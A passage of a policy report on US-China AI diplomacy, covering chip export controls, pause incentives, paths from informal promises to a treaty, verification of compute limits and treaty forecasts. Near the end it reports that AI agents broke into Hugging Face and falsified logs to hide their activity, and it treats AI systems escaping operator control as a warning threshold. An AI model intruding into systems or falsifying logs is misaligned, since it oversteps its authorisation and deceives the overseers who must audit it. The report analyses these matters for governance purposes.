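China has objected to US chip controls since the AI talks began, but it has so far not made their removal a condition for talks or joint statements. In April 2024, as the two governments prepared for Geneva, the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said the United States should honour its promise not to block China's technological progress, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’* (2024). Chinese officials reportedly asked Washington that year to lift the controls. Washington kept them, but China still went to Geneva and endorsed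 the Lima statement six months later.

In December 2025, Trump loosened one export control by announcing that the American company Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Chinese orders were weak, and officials in Beijing encouraged companies to buy domestic chips. This suggests that Beijing values a licence Washington can cancel less than American negotiators might expect. It might value a permanent change, or access to the machines that make chips, much more.

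Chinese companies want American computing power, and many have rented it from data centres in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the calculation to TechCrunch. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit allows ordinary business use but very little frontier work. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

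China's foreign ministry called the U.S. chip rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two governments' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The September texts on AI contain no promise about chips, so Chinese officials were evidently reading the leaders' general commitment to a stable relationship as a limit on new controls. Even if American officials regard an AI understanding as separate from trade, Beijing may accuse them of breaking it when they restrict chips.

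Two days after these protests, Xi repeated his call for cooperation on AI. He also had a way to retaliate. China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, The Straits Times reports.

According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, is also the main American spokesman on the AI dialogue, so he might be well placed to ease controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. But Chinese officials could equally conclude that one American department is pursuing both safety talks and containment, much as Cai feared.

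Congress would resist a trade. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule and said that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). In comments to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, asked what exactly cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with the safety of frontier AI while restricting its access to the computing power behind it.

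### Would a country that is behind want a pause?

China trails the United States in AI, so it has a reason to welcome a pause that would keep the gap from growing. The objection in Beijing is that a pause could lock China into second place. Which argument is stronger depends on how the pause is designed and on China's chances of catching up without one.

Suppose that China is eight months behind the United States, a rough estimate from one essay on Plan A. The other numbers in this example are invented.

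| What happens over the next two years | China's gap at the end |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop building more capable models at once | 8 months |
| Neither may exceed the level the United States has already reached | None |
| No deal, and China catches up | None |
| No deal, and the United States pulls away | 16 months |

If China has a probability p of catching up without a deal, its average gap would be 16 × (1 − p) months. An immediate freeze would leave it eight months behind, which is a smaller gap only if p is below 50 percent. If success would put China eight months ahead rather than level, a freeze is better only if p is below one in three. A common ceiling is more attractive to Beijing because Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it. For the same reason, Washington would probably insist on a freeze. The two governments could then lose time arguing over which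 deal to adopt, as in Fearon's model.

Chinese leaders have some reason to hope they can catch up. Xiao writes that Silicon Valley was shocked by how close Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the American frontier. New chip controls lower China's chances, which should make a pause more appealing, but they also strengthen the suspicion that any American proposal is meant to hold China back. The calculation leaves out the danger from AI itself. Leaders who thought that danger serious enough could accept a lasting gap.

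If both countries accepted the same limit on model capability, the United States would still have far more computing power. American companies could run more copies of an equally capable model, and they could pull ahead quickly if the deal collapsed. China would therefore have reason to demand looser chip controls, or a cap on both countries' chips, as part of any such deal.

China's record on nuclear weapons supports this reading, because China has repeatedly avoided limits that would have locked in its inferiority. It rejected the 1963 test ban, which would have stopped its first nuclear test. It signed the full test ban in September 1996, within two months of finishing its last series of tests, but has never ratified it. In 2019 and 2020 it refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, saying that its own was much smaller.

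### Which legal form suits Beijing

China is not opposed to treaties in general. It belongs to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement that created China's AI organisation as a treaty. In that case, Beijing chose the design and the headquarters.

China has more often relied on political texts in its dealings with the United States. The two governments set out the basis of their relationship in three joint communiqués, in 1972, 1979 and 1982. The United States does not regard these as legally binding, but Chinese officials still cite the 1982 text when they accuse Washington of breaking its word on arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing treats a consensus between leaders as a real commitment that officials then carry out. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that working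 teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

An informal agreement on a statement or an incident channel gives China equal standing with the United States and keeps foreign inspectors out. It is less suitable for a bargain in which China slows its AI developers in exchange for looser US chip controls, because the next US president could restore the controls in weeks. Beijing would have a stronger reason to want a binding text for that bargain.

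The number of Chinese agencies involved is another reason to start informally. The foreign ministry led the Geneva talks in 2024. In September 2026 the commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither ministry could carry out a broad deal alone, because the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, the industry ministry oversees chips and telecommunications, and the armed forces answer to a Party commission that Xi chairs. A rule on military AI would need that commission's cooperation, which trade negotiators cannot promise.

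China also lacks a single government office for testing frontier models. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The association is a network, so it could compare testing methods with foreign counterparts but could not give orders to companies or the military. Xiao sees a similar problem in both China and the United States: experts on frontier AI mostly work outside government, and the officials who would manage a crisis lack their knowledge. She suggests that agencies first name emergency contact points, which could later become a permanent channel.

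Xi could overrule a reluctant ministry, so the division of work among agencies would not stop a deal he wanted. It would slow agreement on the details, but an informal text lets the two governments announce the principle before settling them.

### How an allied position would look from Beijing

A common position among the United States and its allies could make an American offer more believable. Washington can relax its own chip rules, but China also wants chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and only the Dutch and Japanese governments can license all of those exports. If the three governments had already agreed on which controls they would relax in return for a Chinese promise, Beijing could be surer that they would relax them.

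So far the bloc has mostly agreed on what to withhold, and such a position would look like a coalition against China. Beijing already complains that Washington interferes in its trade with other countries. In November, its foreign ministry rejected political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The new chip rule adds to the impression of rival camps because Indonesia, one of the five countries that need licences, is a founding member of China's AI organisation. Xiao notes that some in Washington, in turn, see that organisation as an answer to Pax Silica.

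In September, European leaders raised the idea of an international institution. That idea is closer to China's declared position than to Trump's, so Beijing might welcome a common position that Europeans had helped to write. Beijing could also use the difference to divide the bloc, by praising the European idea while reaching an agreement with Trump. The allies would be more likely to seem to be making an offer if they named a concession and let American officials present it privately in the AI dialogue. A public declaration on the eve of a summit would look more like pressure.

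### Terms for each level of content

The entries in the table are judgements from China's statements and past conduct.

| Level | What China would probably require | What it would probably refuse | Form it would probably prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Equal standing and freedom to use its own wording | Language that presents Chinese AI as the danger | Separate statements with matching sentences |
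| Commitment on conduct | The same duties for both countries and jointly written definitions | Reviews of Chinese models under American rules | An informal text that agencies fill in |
| Limit on development | A common ceiling, equal inspections and relief from chip controls or a cap on both countries' chips | A freeze that leaves the controls in place | A binding text, if chip relief is part of the bargain |

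China has already accepted joint statements on terms like these. Keeping models away from terrorists and criminals is a promising subject for a commitment on conduct. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends it for official talks, along with tests for dangerous capabilities, and Xiao considers it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington imposed some before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway, so this request is probably a preference rather than a condition. It may become firmer when officials have to share information about their companies' failures.

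A limit on development would require the United States to give up either part of its lead or part of its control over chips. China would have to open its data centres to inspection and trust that American laboratories were obeying the same limit. The Chinese government has not said publicly what it would accept in return.

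## How would an informal agreement become a treaty?

China would have its strongest reason to want a binding agreement if it slowed its AI developers in exchange for looser chip controls. Neither government has published a plan for turning the September promises into one. Researchers have described several ways to do this, but they disagree about whether a treaty should be the aim.

### Five published plans

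The most cautious plan is in MacCarthy and Schonander's (2026) paper for the Brookings Institution, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical officials to meet regularly and share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. Neither government would offer anything in return for the other's restraint, and the officials would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Their model is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They think Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and context of that announcement, because each government already had its own reasons for wanting humans to stay in control. Red lines could follow once the meetings had restored some trust.

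In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would spread useful methods and let each government judge how well the other understands a risk. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. He regards binding agreements as a bonus.

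Both plans rule out trading chip controls for safety promises. Sheehan thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Keeping the two subjects separate protects the talks from trade disputes, but it removes the bargain China would probably demand before accepting a limit on development. Under either plan, officials would need a separate negotiation to reach a treaty with limits.

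Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts that a process of at least one to two years would produce a set of overlapping arrangements instead of a single arms control treaty. Expert bodies would compare how they evaluate models, security officials and diplomats would oversee those bodies, and small confidence-building measures would first address cyberattacks and biological misuse. The main obstacle is that the ability to test frontier models lies with people who have little authority, not with the officials in charge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluates leading companies' models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days.

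Plan A is far more ambitious. The AI Futures Project, which created it, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040* says the United States and China would declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world would pause new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume under rules that opened every frontier company's algorithms to inspection by all. The pause would therefore come before the detailed terms. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that repeated shocks from new models would first convince a US president that he could not control the race alone.

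Neither account of Plan A includes a stage in which US allies settle their aims beforehand. Alexander expects the two powers to bring in other countries later, as observers with little or no vote. In return, those countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He describes the chip suppliers outside the United States and China as client states on "very short leashes". That is optimistic, because the Netherlands and Japan took most of a year to match the American export controls of 2022.

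MIRI's technical governance team has written a complete text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also sketch a hypothetical path to it:

- The two heads of state issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.
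- Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
- Governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
- The full agreement takes effect, and governments use the time it buys to prepare for superintelligence.

Washington and Beijing have begun this path out of order. They have promised an incident channel but made no promise about AI-driven cyberattacks.

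| Plan | Informal part | Binding part | When other countries join | What leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical meetings, perhaps matching statements | None intended | Later, through a network of specialised officials | Trust gained in regular meetings |
| Sheehan | Exchanges, with each country acting separately | A possible bonus | No stage given | Evidence that parallel action is not enough |
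| Asia Society | Evaluation channels and small confidence-building measures | No single treaty expected | In time, through a global organisation | Agencies with both expertise and authority |
| Plan A | No separate stage described | A verified pause, then joint regulation | After the US-China deal | Alarm about new models, then long negotiations |
| Scher and colleagues | Declarations, reports and advance notices | Limits and inspections | Talks from the start, commitments before the full agreement | Growing political will |

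None of the five plans has the United States and its allies agree on a common position before Washington approaches Beijing. Scher and colleagues come closest, since they would start conversations among interested governments early, but alongside the US-China declaration. The planners reason that the two leading countries can bring most others along. That argument concerns how to get a deal quickly and doesn't show what the allies will do.

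### What a treaty would have to add

A treaty that limits AI development has to define what it limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI can do that, so under the draft, governments would presume that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

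The limits have to be numbers that somebody can check. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the 10²⁴ limit is below what companies had already reached by 2025. Existing models could stay in use.

They would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach 10²² calculations.

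These numbers would go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. The computing needed to match a model at today's ceiling would then be:

computing needed after n years = 10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

After a little over four years the figure is 10²², so a developer could match that model without asking permission. A single invention can bring much of this progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress.

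In response, Scher and colleagues would let a technical body change the thresholds, subject to a veto by an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to check than chips. Senators might object to both provisions, because the treaty's central thresholds could change without another Senate vote and American scientists would be barred from some research.

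A treaty would also need a declared list of chips and data centres. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave 15,000 of every million untraced, more than 900 times the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. Plan A calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the computing power would need more than a decade to start a runaway improvement in AI. Governments that accepted Plan A's calculation could settle for a much less intrusive search.

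Inspectors would visit declared sites routinely and suspected sites on demand. In the MIRI team's text, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council has to approve each of these inspections by consensus. The United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the team used as a model, an inspection on demand goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty would need a rule closer to that one, or each government would have to rely on its spies.

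Scher and colleagues would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, their text permits cyber sabotage and military strikes against projects aimed at superintelligence, including those of member states. Washington and Beijing both seem very unlikely to sign a clause that authorises attacks on their own data centres.

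The MIRI team's text also has a much stricter exit rule than usual. A country can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice. Under the MIRI team's text, a country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters. Plan A would serve the same purpose by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its machines before its rival could seize them.

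Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why that destruction matters so much. Plan A holds back software but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down with those machines intact, developers would resume the race with about 10,000 times as much computing power.

### Which checks exist now

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), two MIRI researchers assessed verification methods, assuming that a well-resourced government would try to defeat them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but the researchers thought the vast majority of methods needed years of development. The table updates their assessment where later evidence allows.

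| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records | Where large data centres probably are | Available |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site holds, and whether any leave | Available, if governments grant access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Available, but informants need protection |
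| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions exist, but a government might defeat them |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the chips are not part of a large training run | Feasible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether a site's records are true | Needs a data centre that both governments trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip is computing, without revealing the code | In development |
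| Sealed tests of a model | How the model performs on agreed tests | Basic versions only, and the tests themselves are immature |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal goes to the chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the secret key that identifies it and using the key somewhere else. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can indicate which country its chips are in. Scher and colleagues would not rely on such tools alone, because an owner who is hiding chips can decline to update them.

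Slow data links can carry a model's answers but hinder training across groups of chips, which requires exchanging far more data. Suppose a group of 128 chips answers users' questions and writes 100,000 word fragments a second. Sending that text out takes about 400 kilobytes a second. If the same chips joined other groups to train a model with 100 billion parameters, they might have to exchange 200 gigabytes for each update. Over a link just fast enough for the text, one update would take almost six days, and training takes many thousands of updates. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code. The method becomes weaker as developers learn to train models with fewer exchanges between distant sites.

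In a 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommended combining six largely independent methods so that verification could still work if one failed. They proposed security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and reports from people such as whistleblowers. Progress on the equipment has been slow. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years. In July 2026, Alexander estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was still one to two years away.

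Plan A's creators expect that AI will eventually make cheating very hard, partly through reliable lie detection. But *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, says these abilities would still be weak when the deal had to start. For now, inspectors could reliably check what chips compute only if governments gave them very deep access.

### When inspection reveals too much

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to walk through a data centre and read its records doesn't need a perfect secure processor. A 2020 argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman casts doubt on this solution. They argued that arms control is rare, even though arms races are expensive, because inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to defeat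 it. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

The argument fits in one line. Let a be the least access that would satisfy the suspicious government, and b the most access that the inspected government can safely allow. A verified deal is possible only if:

a ≤ b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials would need to see 60 percent of a Chinese data centre's activity to rule out secret training, and that Chinese officials could allow at most 40 percent without exposing military work and trade secrets. No verified deal would then be possible, even if both governments wanted one. Replacing the missing equipment with more visits would not help, because American officials would still need to see more than China could allow.

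AI makes this conflict severe. The same data centre may serve a bank, a laboratory and an army. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that arms control is hardest for technologies like this, whose military and civilian uses are closely intertwined and hard to tell apart. The MIRI team concedes that verification could leak sensitive information. Under its draft treaty, inspectors would pass on only what is relevant, but the technical body would give everything it collects to the American and Chinese governments. A full list of data centres would help both governments check compliance, but it would also identify targets for the strikes that the treaty permits.

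Plan A would give up much of the secrecy that inspections could compromise. If companies must publish their algorithms anyway, inspectors have less to expose. Friedman objects that China would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are also the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse.

Governments can also close the gap by using a secure processor or a slow data link, which would give officials the same assurance while revealing less. Or they can start with a promise that requires less assurance, such as the incident channel, since a missed warning would do far less harm than a secret training run.

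### From a promise to a treaty article

In September 2026 the two governments published matching promises about a channel. The table shows how that commitment could develop. Its wording is invented, except for the summary of the September promise.

| Stage | Possible wording | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The two countries will establish a channel for AI incidents | Matching statements |
| Working line | Each side will keep a named official on duty at all hours | Exchange of letters, not binding |
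| Threshold | Each side intends to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system has escaped its operator's control and entered computers in the other country | Memorandum, not binding |
| Domestic duty | Developers must report such an event to their government within 12 hours | National law in each country |
| Binding duty | Each party shall give this warning | Executive agreement |
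| Treaty article | A party that suspects an unreported event may demand an explanation within five days | Treaty, with the Senate's consent |

Officials could set up the working line in weeks. It needs named contacts, interpreters and regular test calls. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested something similar in July, a commitment to make contact between scheduled meetings when something urgent happened.

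Agreeing on the threshold would take longer. American and Chinese officials could work from real cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and ask whether each government would have wanted a call, how soon, and with what details. At this stage they could also add a promise to pass warnings on to allies.

The channel depends most on a domestic duty to report incidents, which each country can create without the other's consent. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but generally allows them 15 days. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, though officials wrote them for network failures and attacks in general. An American president who promised a 24-hour warning would need a federal rule with a shorter deadline, and probably a statute.

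With that rule in place, a binding duty would add little burden. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable promise to notify each other at once of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. A president could probably make a similar agreement on AI warnings without a vote, since it would not limit any weapons.

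A duty to warn would therefore reach the Senate mainly as one article of a larger treaty. That treaty would add the dispute procedure and the exit rule, and the existing channel would carry the treaty's daily notices about training runs and inspections. American and Soviet officials similarly sent notices under the 1991 arms treaty through the risk reduction centres they had set up in 1987.

A serious accident could shorten these stages. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl in 1986. Officials who already had an agreed threshold and a working communication line would have a text to offer when leaders suddenly wanted a treaty.

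### How an informal deal prepares a treaty

Officials who use a channel learn whom to call and how far to trust the answer, but only if the right people take part. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. They say the talks at Geneva in 2024 drifted into politics and trade because the teams were mismatched.

Informal reports also produce data that negotiators can use later. Suppose China privately declared 40 large data centres and American intelligence had found 43. Officials could ask about the other three before any treaty depended on the answer. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments gather such intelligence before an agreement takes effect, so that they can compare the declarations with it.

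Domestic rules may help most in turning an informal agreement into a treaty. Asia Society reports that an American executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most powerful models before release, for classified tests of their cyber abilities. If Congress made such tests compulsory, senators voting on a treaty would be deciding whether to promise China something American companies already did. Asia Society sees a possible Chinese counterpart in a national framework, updated in September 2025, that grades AI risks, including misuse and loss of control. Officials could compare the two systems informally and use the matching parts as treaty definitions.

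### How an informal deal takes a treaty's place

A working channel between the two governments could create the false comfort that critics of weak deals fear. If the governments handled visible incidents well, such as the failure of a hospital system, voters might stop asking for a treaty on training runs, which people don't notice.

Washington could also use up its leverage. If the president relaxed chip controls in return for an informal promise, he would have less to offer for a binding one. He could relax them for a year at a time to keep some leverage, but Chinese officials have shown little enthusiasm for licences that Washington can cancel. Similarly, if Beijing voluntarily let inspectors into some data centres, it could not demand much in return for letting them in again.

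An informal arrangement also depends on the people who run it. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel and the State Department's post for critical and emerging technology both ended after the change of president in 2025, chiefly because diplomats and White House staff ran the talks without an institution that had both expertise and authority. A new president would find it harder to abandon a federal reporting law or a permanent testing office than a telephone contact at the Treasury.

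In past cases where an informal promise led to a binding agreement, the agreement opened for signature an average of three years later. At that pace, a treaty based on the September promises would open for signature in September 2029, eight months after Trump leaves office.

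## How likely is it that an informal agreement comes first?

Dating a treaty to September 2029 assumes that there will be one. "An informal agreement will come first" could mean that any treaty the governments make will follow an informal agreement, or that they will reach an informal agreement by a certain date. Neither claim gives the chance of a treaty. If there were a treaty in five of 100 possible futures, and an informal agreement preceded it in four of those five, the first claim would be 80 percent likely to hold, but a treaty would still be only 5 percent likely.

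Each chance also falls if the US bloc has to agree on a common position first, because that adds a condition.

### Forecasts of a treaty

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has asked two questions about a treaty. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* is about whether the United States and China will sign one. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about whether both will be parties, which normally requires ratification as well. The table also includes an earlier forecast for the second question from Metaculus and a later one from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

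| Question | Date of reading | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both have signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

The chance that both countries are parties is a little over half the chance that both have signed. That difference would make sense if forecasters doubted that the Senate would approve a signed treaty, but only 19 people had answered the question about signing, so the difference may be partly noise.

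The estimate for 2030 fell from 20 to 16 percent mostly because less time remained. If the yearly chance of a treaty stayed constant, 20 percent in October 2024 would become about 17 percent in August 2025. By the same calculation, the August 2025 estimate of 16 percent would fall to about 12 percent in November 2026. This does not account for the three Trump-Xi meetings of 2026.

These forecasts cover more than treaties that limit AI development. They also count a treaty that only "monitors" AI, which could require only reporting, and the word "treaty" may include binding agreements that never go to the Senate.

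Definitions matter just as much for informal agreements. Mantic's question about the official AI dialogue counts near-identical statements as a joint statement if the two governments release them within 24 hours, even in separate documents. The texts of September 2026 might meet that condition. But the question also requires cabinet-level officials or their deputies to sign or formally endorse the statement, and a fact sheet may not qualify.

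Specialists are more doubtful about a treaty than the Metaculus users were. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters from Metaculus began judging which smaller steps, known as confidence-building measures, could succeed between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear weapons.

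### A forecast that starts with an alarm

A 2023 forecast estimated the chance of a US-China agreement to regulate large training runs. It assumed that officials and the public in both countries had become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures were politically possible, and that campaigners were pushing hard for a deal.

On those assumptions, the forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what to seek from China, and a 70 percent chance that serious negotiations with Beijing would follow if they did. The chance of both is about 40 percent. The forecaster relied on introspection for the two estimates because they found no good data on how often governments conclude the agreements that people propose.

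The estimate of how long it would take is based on more historical evidence. The forecaster took a weighted average of the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian strategic arms control | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
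| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, but it would be 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspectors. The forecaster shortened the 4.5 years to about four because frightened leaders would probably hurry, and gave a 90 percent interval of two to eight years.

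The 40 percent is the chance of serious talks if there is an alarm, not the chance of a deal, and the four years apply only if those talks succeed. There may never be an alarm. If the chance of one were 50 percent, the chance of serious talks would be about 20 percent.

The forecaster also thought it at least 40 percent likely that such an agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. This is the only published estimate of the order of events found for this report. The forecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the easiest route would be for the United States and its allies to agree on a common position and then make a deal with China, and a 30 percent chance that it would be a purely bilateral deal. American diplomacy since then has followed the bilateral route.

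### The odds for Plan A

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of Plan A's creators put the chance of their proposal for a verified US-China slowdown happening at 3 to 15 percent. All five thought an almost unrestrained race was the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators, give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording may explain the higher range. Kokotajlo had also revised his own estimate soon after publication, according to Lawfare.

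These figures are little evidence of whether a weaker limit is possible, because Plan A needs a training pause, a count of nearly all the world's AI chips and open research. A six-month mutual pause would not qualify. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a scenario in which America "makes only good choices", which is a demanding condition. The announcement of *AI 2040* still calls the scenario "plausible enough to aim for".

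Such a deal might not last either. Friedman reports that the project's own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48 percent, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Together, the two estimates imply only about a 2 to 8 percent chance that Plan A happens and then survives a decade intact.

The creators' odds also leave the question of order open, because they do not separate an informal version of the deal from a treaty.

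### What the incidents of 2026 changed

According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Such incidents make an agreement on warnings more likely because a government that detects an intrusion may mistake it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate.

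Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold the dialogue, before the summer's incidents, but the incidents may have changed its subject. In May Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. By September the two governments were promising a channel for AI incidents. This change is the best evidence that the incidents influenced diplomacy, though officials might have chosen the channel anyway because it was easy to agree on at a summit.

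The effect had limits. The governments published no threshold for a warning, and VOA notes that no written statement included the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen. Neither government offered to limit development in response to the incidents. The known victims were also outside China, so a break-in by one power's system on the other's territory would be a much harder test.

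### When laboratories ask for a slowdown

Hamamoto reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. On 22 November, three days after Shenzhen, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence.

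These appeals should make a limit somewhat more likely, because a president who worries about harming American industry has less reason to worry when industry leaders ask for restraint. So far the response has come mainly from people who cannot conclude a deal. Eleven days after Amodei's essay, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. Trump settled for voluntary measures at home, and Beijing attacked the essay, which had also called for tighter chip controls. An appeal from an American company can therefore reduce China's interest if it calls for both a slowdown and keeping China behind.

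A domestic limit could have more effect. In August, Plan A suggested that Washington might start by regulating American AI labs and then seek international coordination. It argued that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer advanced American models to learn from. Congress has not passed such a limit, but if it did, Beijing could respond with a matching promise, and an informal agreement would then come before any treaty.

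### A change in the American lead

A larger American lead makes small agreements more likely and large ones less likely. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve talks. But NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that China gains if it tries to speed up while everyone else slows down, and that the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed the rules. An American president who accepts that argument has no reason to trade away a comfortable lead.

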